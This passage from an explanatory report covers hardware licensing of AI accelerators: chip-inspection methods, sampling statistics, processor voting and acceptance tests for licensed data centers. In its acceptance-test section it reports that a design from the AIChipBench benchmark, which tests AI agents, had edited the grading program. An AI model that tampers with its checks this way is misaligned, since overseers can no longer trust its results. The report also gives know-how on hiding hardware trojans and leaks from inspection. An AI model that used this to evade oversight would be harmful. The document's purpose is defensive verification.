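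Designers can avoid using cells that look alike. Excluding nine cell types from a 28 nm processor design increased its area by 0.013%, its power use by 0.022% and its signal delay by 0.047%. An attacker could still insert the excluded cells, but they would not resemble anything in the approved layout. A buyer who wants inspectable license blocks should require this in the specification, because nobody can make the change after manufacture.

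The study considers only attackers who swap one standard cell for another. A foundry could also alter the manufacturing process without changing the visible layout. Dorschel and colleagues think no practical defense exists against a foundry with unlimited freedom to cheat.

### From a test chip to an AI accelerator

The inspected area of the 28 nm chip was just under one square millimeter, while an H100 measures 814 square millimeters. At the same speed, one microscope would need about 3.5 years to photograph an H100, and 40 microscopes would need about a month. The H100's smaller features would also require sharper images, and halving the width of each pixel quadruples the number of pixels.

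There would also be more false alarms. At the 28 nm rate, checking a chip with a billion cells would produce about 245,000. Spending one minute on each would take one person about two years of full-time work.

Determining whether a scanned chip layout matches the source code of a hardware design is also an open research problem, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). Puschner and colleagues had an easier task because they compared each chip with its layout file rather than its source code.

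### X-rays and infrared light

X-rays can pass through a chip, so they might eventually let an owner inspect the same chips that go into service. The sharpest images here come from a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that produces very bright X-rays. Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* describes 3D images of a commercial chip at 4 nm resolution. The chip was made with a 7 nm process, which is much closer to the H100's process than the 28 nm chip's was.

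But the researchers had to cut out a sample less than 5 micrometers wide, which destroyed the chip. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reports that collecting data from this sample took 40 hours, and that a synchrotron upgrade could in theory reduce this to an hour. Even at an hour per sample, one instrument would take about 4,700 years to cover an H100. Imaging a single license block is more realistic. If 10,000 blocks occupy 0.5% of the chip, each covers about 400 square micrometers, or at least 21 samples. That would take 35 days at the original speed and perhaps one day after the upgrade.

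In *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*, Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the method is too slow for large-scale inspection, and they plan to speed it up by using the regular structure of chips. Their institute has also imaged a 16 nm chip at a resolution of 18.9 nm with laminography, a related technique that doesn't require an isolated sample.

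A laboratory can now image chips without a synchrotron, though at a coarser resolution. Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026) built an X-ray scanner around an electron microscope at NIST, described in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*. It imaged about 1,200 cubic micrometers of a 130 nm chip in just over ten hours, compared with about 240 hours with the previous detector. The region covered nearly the area of one license block. However, the resolution of 75 to 80 nm is too coarse for the finest wires in an H100, and the researchers first had to thin the chip.

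Less detailed X-ray scans can leave a chip intact. *Design Guidelines for In-line X-ray Inspection in Advanced Packaging Technology* (2026) includes scans of an Nvidia P100, an older accelerator, at 0.7 and 1.28 micrometers. Such scans can show connections in the package and might reveal an extra component, but not a changed transistor.

Huang's infrared method is much faster and cheaper. Silicon blocks visible light but lets near-infrared light through, so a modified digital camera can photograph the circuits from the back of the chip. An automated version takes a few seconds per square millimeter. At five seconds per square millimeter, imaging a chip the size of an H100 would take just over an hour.

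The drawback of infrared imaging is its resolution of about one micrometer. At 130 nm, this is fine enough to try to count the logic gates. At 22 nm, Huang estimates that it can limit any hidden addition to a couple of dozen flip-flops (one-bit memory elements). On the most advanced processes, infrared could reliably reveal a trojan only if specially designed scan tests forced the trojan to use hundreds of extra gates.

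bunniestudios' *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026) applies the method to memory in the 22 nm Baochip-1x. The images can't show individual memory cells, but they do show the number of memory blocks and columns. Huang concludes that someone could hide several kilobytes of memory in an uninspected chip but at most a few dozen bytes in an inspected one. That is a large improvement, though an encryption key needs only 32 bytes.

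| Method | Finest detail | Time needed | Effect on the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscope | A few nanometers | 36 hours for about 1 mm² at 28 nm | Destroys it |
| Synchrotron X-rays, isolated sample | 4 nm | 40 hours for a sample under 5 micrometers wide | Destroys it |
| Laboratory X-rays | 75–80 nm | 10 hours for 1,200 cubic micrometers | Requires destructive thinning |
| X-ray scan of the package | About 0.7 micrometers | Varies with the scanner and the detail | Leaves it intact |
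| Infrared camera | About 1 micrometer | Seconds per mm² | Leaves it intact |

According to bunniestudios' *Infra-Red, In Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, Huang developed the infrared method for small packages that allow light through the back of the silicon. On an accelerator, an inspector would first have to remove the cooling equipment, and the manufacturer should polish the back of the chip so that the image is clear. Huang expects the method to be most useful for small security chips made with processes around 22 or 28 nm.

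A flexHEG guarantee processor could be one of those chips. Petrie and Aarne note the advantages of putting it on the accelerator's own die instead. Signals that stay inside the chip would be harder to tamper with, and nobody could divert accelerators before the guarantee processor was in place, because the same masks would print both.

### How many chips to inspect

Destructive inspection ruins the chips it examines, so it can only put a likely upper limit on how many of the chips that go into service are altered. Suppose a fraction f of a large batch is altered, and an inspector picks n chips at random and recognizes every altered one. The chance of picking no altered chips is (1 − f)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of picking at least one, n must be at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − f), which is about 3/f when f is small.

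| Share of chips altered | Chips to inspect | Value destroyed at $30,000 per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | $9 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $90 million |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | $900 million |

If the inspector recognizes an altered chip only half the time, these numbers double.

A change to the shared masks is much easier to find because it appears in every chip made with them, so one thorough inspection could reveal it. The foundry may use several sets of masks or replace worn ones, so the inspector should examine at least one chip from each set. All the buyers could share the cost and the results, which might make even a month of work on 40 microscopes affordable.

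Destructive inspection makes it almost impossible to catch tampering limited to a few targeted chips. If one chip in a batch of 10,000 is altered, an inspector would have to destroy 9,500 chips to have a 95% chance of finding it.

If an owner tests a sample of 299 chips and finds none altered, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the batch is altered. In a data center of 10,000 chips, that still allows nearly 100 altered ones. This might reassure an owner worried about a mass shutdown, but it offers little reassurance about leaks, because a single altered chip could send out an encryption key. The owner therefore still needs a gateway, however many chips pass inspection.

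Owners can also make targeting harder by buying from a distributor that assigns chips to buyers at random from a large stock, so that no one at the factory can know which ones a particular company will receive. Random assignment doesn't protect against tampering during delivery. Huang observes that few buyers return a package for arriving a day late, even though a delay could give someone time to tamper with it. Owners should therefore sample chips after delivery, not at the factory.

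### Why inspecting only the license blocks is not enough

Inspecting only the license blocks on 299 chips would take about five years of microscope time, compared with about 1,000 years for the whole chips. The blocks on each chip would cover about four square millimeters in total, which one microscope could photograph in about six days at the 28 nm speed.

A clean result would show that the blocks contain the right gates, but not that they are isolated from the owner's data. An extra wire outside a block could bring data into it, and images taken from the back of the chip might not show it. A trojan elsewhere on the chip could also copy data to the network connection without involving the license circuit.

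A better plan would start from the places where data can leave the chip. These include the circuit that collects nonces, the network connections, the test ports and any microcontroller that can reach them. The inspector would trace the wires leading to each exit, then check the license blocks and their surroundings. This would take longer than photographing only the license blocks but less time than photographing the whole chip. It would leave most of the arithmetic circuits unchecked, so it could not show that the chip's results are correct.

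### Processors from rival makers

An owner who distrusts every manufacturer could combine processors from several of them. In the flexHEG proposal, for example, two rival blocs would build guarantee processors whose outputs must match. Aarne and Petrie say other countries could trust the device as long as they believed the two blocs weren't colluding. They think a rise in security costs from, for example, 5% to 10% of the chip's cost would be tolerable.

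Requiring all processors to agree gives the maker of each one a kill switch. Suppose processors A and B report that a license is valid, while C wrongly reports that it has expired. The chip stops if all three must agree, but keeps running if two are enough.

For illustration, suppose each processor independently has a 1% chance of being bad, and any bad processors work together:

| Arrangement | Bad processors needed to stop the chip | Bad processors needed to pass a false result | Chance that bad processors can stop the chip |
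|---|---|---|---|
| One processor | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| Two that must agree | 1 | 2 | 2% |
| Three that must agree | 1 | 3 | 3% |
| Two out of three | 2 | 2 | 0.03% |

Two-out-of-three voting protects lawful users much better, but the owner has to replace a failed processor promptly. Until then, the remaining two must agree, so either one can stop the chip.

The voting circuit must be trustworthy too. It needs only a few logic gates to check whether at least two of the three processors vote to run, so a manufacturer could build it with large, old-fashioned transistors that are easy to inspect. For the two-bloc design, Aarne and Petrie suggest protecting the comparison with nested enclosures from different blocs.

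If each processor generated its own nonce, all three would differ and the vote would have no majority. The processors would instead need a counter or a shared random value from the owner's gateway. This would also help to prevent leaks, since a single dishonest processor could not choose what the device sent out. The voting circuit should release its output on a fixed schedule to prevent leaks through timing.

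The makers must be independent in practice. Three rival companies may all use the same foundry, which could then alter all three processors. For the same reason, voting among license blocks on one chip can protect the owner only from separate faults in those blocks, not from the chip's manufacturer.

### Programmable chips and old processors

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose logic the user configures after buying it. Its manufacturer doesn't know which part of the chip will perform a sensitive function, so a targeted trojan would be harder to plan. Huang used an FPGA for Precursor, an open security device, but found that it made the device expensive. The manufacturer could still tamper with the fixed parts of an FPGA, such as the circuit that loads the configuration.

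If the license circuit is built on an FPGA, an owner who can reconfigure it can replace it with one that always grants approval. To prevent this, the owner and the issuer would have to load an approved configuration together and then lock it. An FPGA is better suited to the gateway, because the gateway belongs to the owner and can't grant licenses.

A simpler option, drawn from research on nuclear disarmament, is to use an old processor that is easy to inspect. An inspector who measures a warhead's radiation needs to confirm that it is genuine without learning its design, so both sides have to trust the measuring device. *Vintage Electronics for Trusted Radiation Measurements and Verified Dismantlement of Nuclear Weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes a prototype built around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in early home computers. The 6502's designers are very unlikely to have planned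 a trojan for warhead inspections decades later. The chip also has only a few thousand transistors, which are large enough to examine with an ordinary microscope.

A processor this old is far too slow to monitor an accelerator's data, but it might be able to check one combined license a day or take the majority result from three faster processors. Its age wouldn't stop someone from selling a modern imitation, so inspectors would still have to look inside a sample of the chips.

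## Testing a licensed data center before and during use

Inspecting sample chips can show that the factory built the approved design, but not that the issuer answers requests on time or that the data center recovers after a power cut. To check those, the owner has to run the whole system, preferably before any customer depends on it. Nobody has published such a test for licensed AI chips, since no public prototype exists. The procedure below has seven tests for a pilot group of 1,000 chips. It assumes seven-day licenses renewed every 12 hours, 10,000 license blocks per chip and a gateway that the owner controls.

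The owner, issuer and manufacturer should agree on the pass marks before testing starts. The tester should also plant some known faults to check that the tests catch them. *AIChipBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that design accelerators, did this by running its acceptance tests on a correct design and 12 designs with one known defect each. The public tests caught only three defects. Hidden numerical tests caught those three and seven more, including a design with the answers to the public tests built in. Separate checks were needed to catch the last two, which passed every numerical test. One design could not be made into a real circuit, and the other had edited the grading program.

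The tester could plant faults in a data center, such as an extra outgoing message, a wrong answer in one calculation and an unexplained stoppage in the logs. The manufacturer can know what kinds of test to expect, but not the exact jobs or dates. Even if the tests caught 12 out of 12 planted faults, the true miss rate could be as high as 22% (at 95% confidence), and real faults may be harder to catch than planted ones.

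### The acceptance procedure

Tests 1 to 4 need no confidential data. The owner should load real models and customer data only after the chips have passed all seven.

**1. License outage.** Chips should keep running through an outage for as long as their licenses allow. The tester keeps every chip fully loaded, because each license allows a set number of operations and an idle chip would use few of them. Just before a scheduled renewal, the tester disconnects the issuer. No chip may halt in the next 6.5 days. The tester then leaves the link down until the allowances run out, to confirm that each chip warns the owner's software, stops with an error and returns no wrong numbers. All the chips must resume once the issuer reconnects. The tester should also try a link that loses one message in ten, which is harder to handle than a clean disconnection.

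**2. Cold restart during an outage.** During a second outage, the tester cuts power to all 1,000 chips for longer than any standby battery lasts. In Petrie's main design, this resets every allowance to zero. The chips should be working again within, say, two hours, using stored licenses or an emergency signing device at the site. A site with neither will fail the test. Recovery will take longer at full size than in a small pilot. A device that signs 2,300 licenses a second would restart the pilot in 72 minutes, but 10,000 chips would take 12 hours.

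**3. Loss of one signing key holder.** Suppose three of five key holders must sign each license. Each holder in turn goes offline for a day without warning the others. The test passes if no chip misses a renewal. The tester then repeats this with each of the ten possible pairs, because the remaining three holders should be enough. To test recovery without destroying a real key, each holder restores its key from a backup onto a spare device and helps to sign a license for a test chip. These tests can miss a dependency that the holders share, such as a cloud provider or administrator, so the tester should also ask each holder for a list of its suppliers.

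**4. Refused license followed by appeal.** With the agreement of the issuer's management, the tester adds ten pilot chips to the list of stolen chips without telling the staff who handle requests. The owner should receive a signed refusal that cites a published rule, and should win an appeal within five days while the chips keep running. The tester also submits an appeal that deserves to fail, because otherwise an appeals body that approved everyone would pass the test. An issuer may treat a ten-chip drill more fairly than a real dispute with a company its government dislikes, so records of real refusals will be better evidence once they exist.

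**5. Paired runs with different secret data.** The tester runs the same job twice with different model weights and encryption keys, then compares the number, length, destination and timing of the outgoing license messages. If the gateway can predict the nonces, they must match its predictions. Random nonces differ between runs anyway, so comparing them can't show whether they carry data.

Small differences in timing show up only over many runs. An analyst could look at the messages from 100 runs and guess which of two data sets each run used. Blind guessing would get about 50 right and would reach 59 less than 5% of the time, so 59 or more correct guesses should count as a failure. A leak that let the analyst guess correctly 60% of the time would still go undetected almost four times in ten. With 1,000 runs and a failure threshold of 527, it would almost never go undetected. But the test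 could still miss a circuit that waits for a secret trigger, because the circuit could behave normally in every run.

**6. The owner records every byte that leaves the site, using a recorder on each outgoing cable.** Watching only the license connection would miss other traffic, since Petrie and Aarne describe a front-end network that reaches the internet and a separate management network for monitoring the equipment. If the gateway sends one 32-byte request per chip twice a day, a pilot with 1,000 chips should produce 64 kB of requests daily. Standard internet addressing adds at least 40 bytes to each request, so the gateway should write those bytes too.

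To pass the test, the data center's owner must be able to explain every byte recorded on the site's cables. The tester also scans for radio signals, which cable recorders would miss. A complete account shows how much data left the site, but an expected message could still contain hidden data. Accounting for every byte is also practical only before the site opens to customers, because afterward the owner can explain the license and management traffic but not everything its customers send and receive.

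**7. Reference computations.** The pilot chips run jobs with known answers, especially during renewals, restarts and expiry, when the license circuit is most likely to interfere. The jobs use small whole numbers, which a chip can add exactly in any order, so rounding can't explain a mismatch. A chip fails if it gives even one wrong answer without flagging an error. If a chip alters one result in a million, the tester needs to check about three million results for a 95% chance of finding an altered one.

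A tampered chip might detect the reference jobs, so the owner should also check real work. Most of the work in AI models is matrix multiplication, for which the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published a fast check in 1977. To test whether C = AB, the owner picks a random vector r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. If C is wrong, the two differ at least half the time, so 20 checks, each with a new random vector, would miss an error at most about once in a million. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the 20 checks take about 0.6% as many multiplications as repeating the whole calculation. Calculations on real model data involve rounding, so the owner has to allow small differences and could miss a small alteration.

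### How much a pilot can prove

If false halts occur independently at a rate of λ per chip-day, the chance of seeing none in T chip-days is e^(−λT). This chance falls to 5% when λ is about 3/T, which gives the earlier 95% limit.

A pilot of 1,000 chips for 30 days covers 30,000 chip-days, which is only enough to show that the false-halt rate is below one per 10,000 chip-days. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 chips would have ten false halts a day. Showing that the rate is below one per million chip-days takes three million chip-days, which means running 1,000 chips for about eight years or 100,000 chips for 30 days.

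A single false halt raises the limit to about 4.7/T, and two raise it to 6.3/T. Even good hardware, with a true rate of one false halt per three million chip-days, has a 63% chance of at least one in a pilot of that length. The contract should therefore provide for a longer pilot after one false halt instead of rejection.

Ordinary failures make false halts harder to count. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's Llama 3 training run, which had 466 interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 chips. At that rate of one per 1,850 chip-days, the 30-day pilot would have about 16 interruptions even without licenses. If the tester mistook one false halt for an ordinary fault, the pilot would appear to show a false-halt limit of one in 10,000 when the evidence supported only one in 6,300.

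The Llama 3 figures also help in choosing a target for false halts. At the same rate, 100,000 chips would have about 54 interruptions a day. Ten false halts a day would add almost a fifth to that, which an owner would notice. A rate of one false halt per million chip-days would mean one every ten days, which is probably good enough.

These calculations don't cover failures that stop every chip at once. Adding chips to a 30-day pilot gives no more evidence about outages at the issuer, so a pilot with no outages can't rule out an average of one every ten days. It also wouldn't reveal a certificate that expires in month nine. To catch such expiries, the tester should run copies of the gateway and the issuer's servers with their clocks set past each expiry date.

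### A remote-access test on Norwegian buses

Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and the surrounding region, ran a comparable test to find out whether its electric buses could spy on passengers or whether their manufacturers could interfere with them remotely. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* describes taking a new bus from the Chinese company Yutong and a three-year-old bus from the Dutch company VDL inside a mountain. The site, a mine in Sandvika, kept out external signals. The test took place on August 14, 2025, according to a photo caption in Newsday. Experts from the telecom company Telenor and the University of South-Eastern Norway assisted, according to Bus-News.

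The Yutong bus could receive software updates remotely through a Romanian SIM card, and the same connection gave access to the controls for its battery and power supply. The VDL bus could not receive remote updates. Ruter concluded that the manufacturer could "in theory" stop the Yutong bus. Ruter did not report that this had happened, and ScandAsia reports that Ruter found no evidence of misuse. Fortune's *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback* (2025) reports that Yutong told the Guardian it uses the data only for maintenance and improvement.

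Ruter responded by tightening its purchasing requirements and developing firewalls. By June 2026 it could monitor and delay signals before they reached a bus, and it planned to test more vehicles that year, according to Ruter's *How we work with preparedness and security*. In August 2026 the Norwegian government proposed security guidance for public bus buyers, according to Tu.no's *Frykter at utenlandske busser kan true norsk sikkerhet* (2026).

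Two early conclusions from the test were unreliable. Ruter first announced that the cameras on the buses had no internet connection, but stated on its 2026 page that they do send images over the internet, though only to the bus operators. Bus-News reported that removing the SIM card would cut a bus off at once. Tjomsland, one of the experts who assisted with the test, later corrected this. Breivik and Tjomsland (2026) wrote in *ITS Norway mener* that the test had not demonstrated it and that signals could also arrive by Wi-Fi, satellite, Bluetooth or a hidden electronic SIM.

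Chip owners could copy much of Ruter's method, including testing products from two makers at an isolated site, using outside experts and publishing the results. Such a test can show that a connection exists and what it reaches, but it can't rule out other connections, show how a manufacturer would behave in a crisis or cover the next software update. Ruter also tested only one bus of each model, and testing one chip of each model could miss a hidden change that might be in only one chip in 10,000.

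Unlike a bus, an isolated licensed chip will halt when its license runs out, so testers would have about a week unless they had an emergency signing device. Ruter's practice of delaying incoming signals should work well for licenses. A gateway could hold each license for an hour and check it against the published format without affecting a running chip that has days of allowance left. Checking updates is harder for bus owners because, as Breivik and Tjomsland note, manufacturers encrypt them and don't let owners inspect them.

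### After acceptance

The owner should add chips in stages, so that each stage limits the likely damage in the next.

| Stage | Chips | Days | Total chip-days | Upper limit with no false halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 1,000 | 30 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Partial fleet | 10,000 | 60 | 630,000 | 1 in 210,000 |
| Full fleet | 100,000 | 24 | 3.03 million | 1 in 1 million |

After the acceptance tests, the issuer could start by signing 30-day licenses while the gateway records when a seven-day license would have expired. This would reveal delivery problems without stopping any work, but it would not test the circuits that halt the chip.

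The owner should keep its own records for as long as the chips are in use. A power meter on each rack can show when chips stop, even if their own logs are wrong. Petrie and Aarne note that power readings are hard to falsify without physically modifying the equipment. The recorder on the outgoing cables should also stay in place.

Owners should publish each false halt, its cause and the number of chip-days in service. Ten owners with 10,000 chips each would together reach three million chip-days in a month, which would take one owner ten months.

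Red teams hired from outside to attack the system and report its flaws should try to halt licensed chips, extract planted data and alter results. Researchers told Baker and colleagues that hardware firms rarely hire leading security labs to stress-test their products, and Nvidia said it had no program to pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Companies with such programs rarely offer more than $100,000. Even a one-day halt of 10,000 chips would cost several times that, so a larger reward would be easy to justify.

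New firmware in the chip or gateway calls for repeating the restart test, the paired runs, the byte account and the reference computations. A new rule calls for another test of refusal and appeal, and a new signer for another key-holder test. The count of chip-days should also start again for whatever changed. If 10,000 chips receive new firmware every three months, each version gets about 900,000 chip-days, which cannot support a limit lower than one in 300,000.

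The contract should also state when the issuer must suspend enforcement. At one false halt per million chip-days, a fleet of 100,000 chips would have three or more in one day about once in 18 years, so three in a day is a reasonable trigger. A single unexplained outgoing message, altered result or site-wide halt should also trigger suspension. An independent laboratory should confirm the event within a day, because an owner who wanted to escape oversight could fake one.

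License blocks in fixed circuitry have no setting that turns enforcement off, so the issuer would have to suspend enforcement by signing longer licenses. If the chip caps its allowance at seven days, it will still need a renewal every week. Baker and colleagues describe an alternative in which a few of the owner's chips approve the requests, and the outside authority sees every license but cannot refuse one. The blocks would have to recognize the owner's signing key, so the designer must provide for this before manufacture.

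### Who should run each test

An independent laboratory accepted by the license issuer, the chip manufacturer and the data center's owner should run the outage, key-holder and appeal tests, because each of the three could skew the results. The issuer has reason to overlook late licenses and unfair refusals. The manufacturer wants to avoid a recall, and its engineers may repeat in the tests the wrong assumptions they made in the design. The owner may blame the license system for ordinary faults to get compensation or looser enforcement. The owner should still run the tests that involve secret data on its own equipment, with the laboratory checking the method.

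The laboratory's report also leaves the site, so it could reveal information about the owner's work. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting a test's output to something like "pass" or "fail", which can't reveal much. The owner can keep the details of a failure and give the manufacturer only what the repair requires.

| Test | Condition it supports | Who runs it | Pass mark | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
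| License outage | False-halt limit; same results at expiry | Laboratory | No halt for 6.5 days; no wrong numbers at expiry | Partial or irregular network faults |
| Cold restart during an outage | False-halt limit | Laboratory | All chips working within two hours | Slower recovery at full size |
| Loss of a key holder | False-halt limit; published rules only | Laboratory, with every key holder | No missed renewal; backups work | Suppliers that the holders share |
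| Refusal and appeal | Published rules only | Laboratory, with the appeals body | Reasons given; correct decision in five days; chips keep running | Different treatment in a real dispute |
| Paired runs | Leak limit | Owner; laboratory checks the method | Messages don't depend on the data | Random nonces; secret triggers |
| Account of outgoing bytes | Leak limit | Owner; laboratory checks the recorder | No unexplained byte | Data hidden in expected messages |
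| Reference computations | Same results | Owner, with jobs from the laboratory | No unflagged wrong answer | Secret triggers; changes smaller than rounding |
| Pilot and staged rollout | False-halt limit | Owner; laboratory classifies each halt | Upper limit below the agreed rate | Rare failures that stop every chip |
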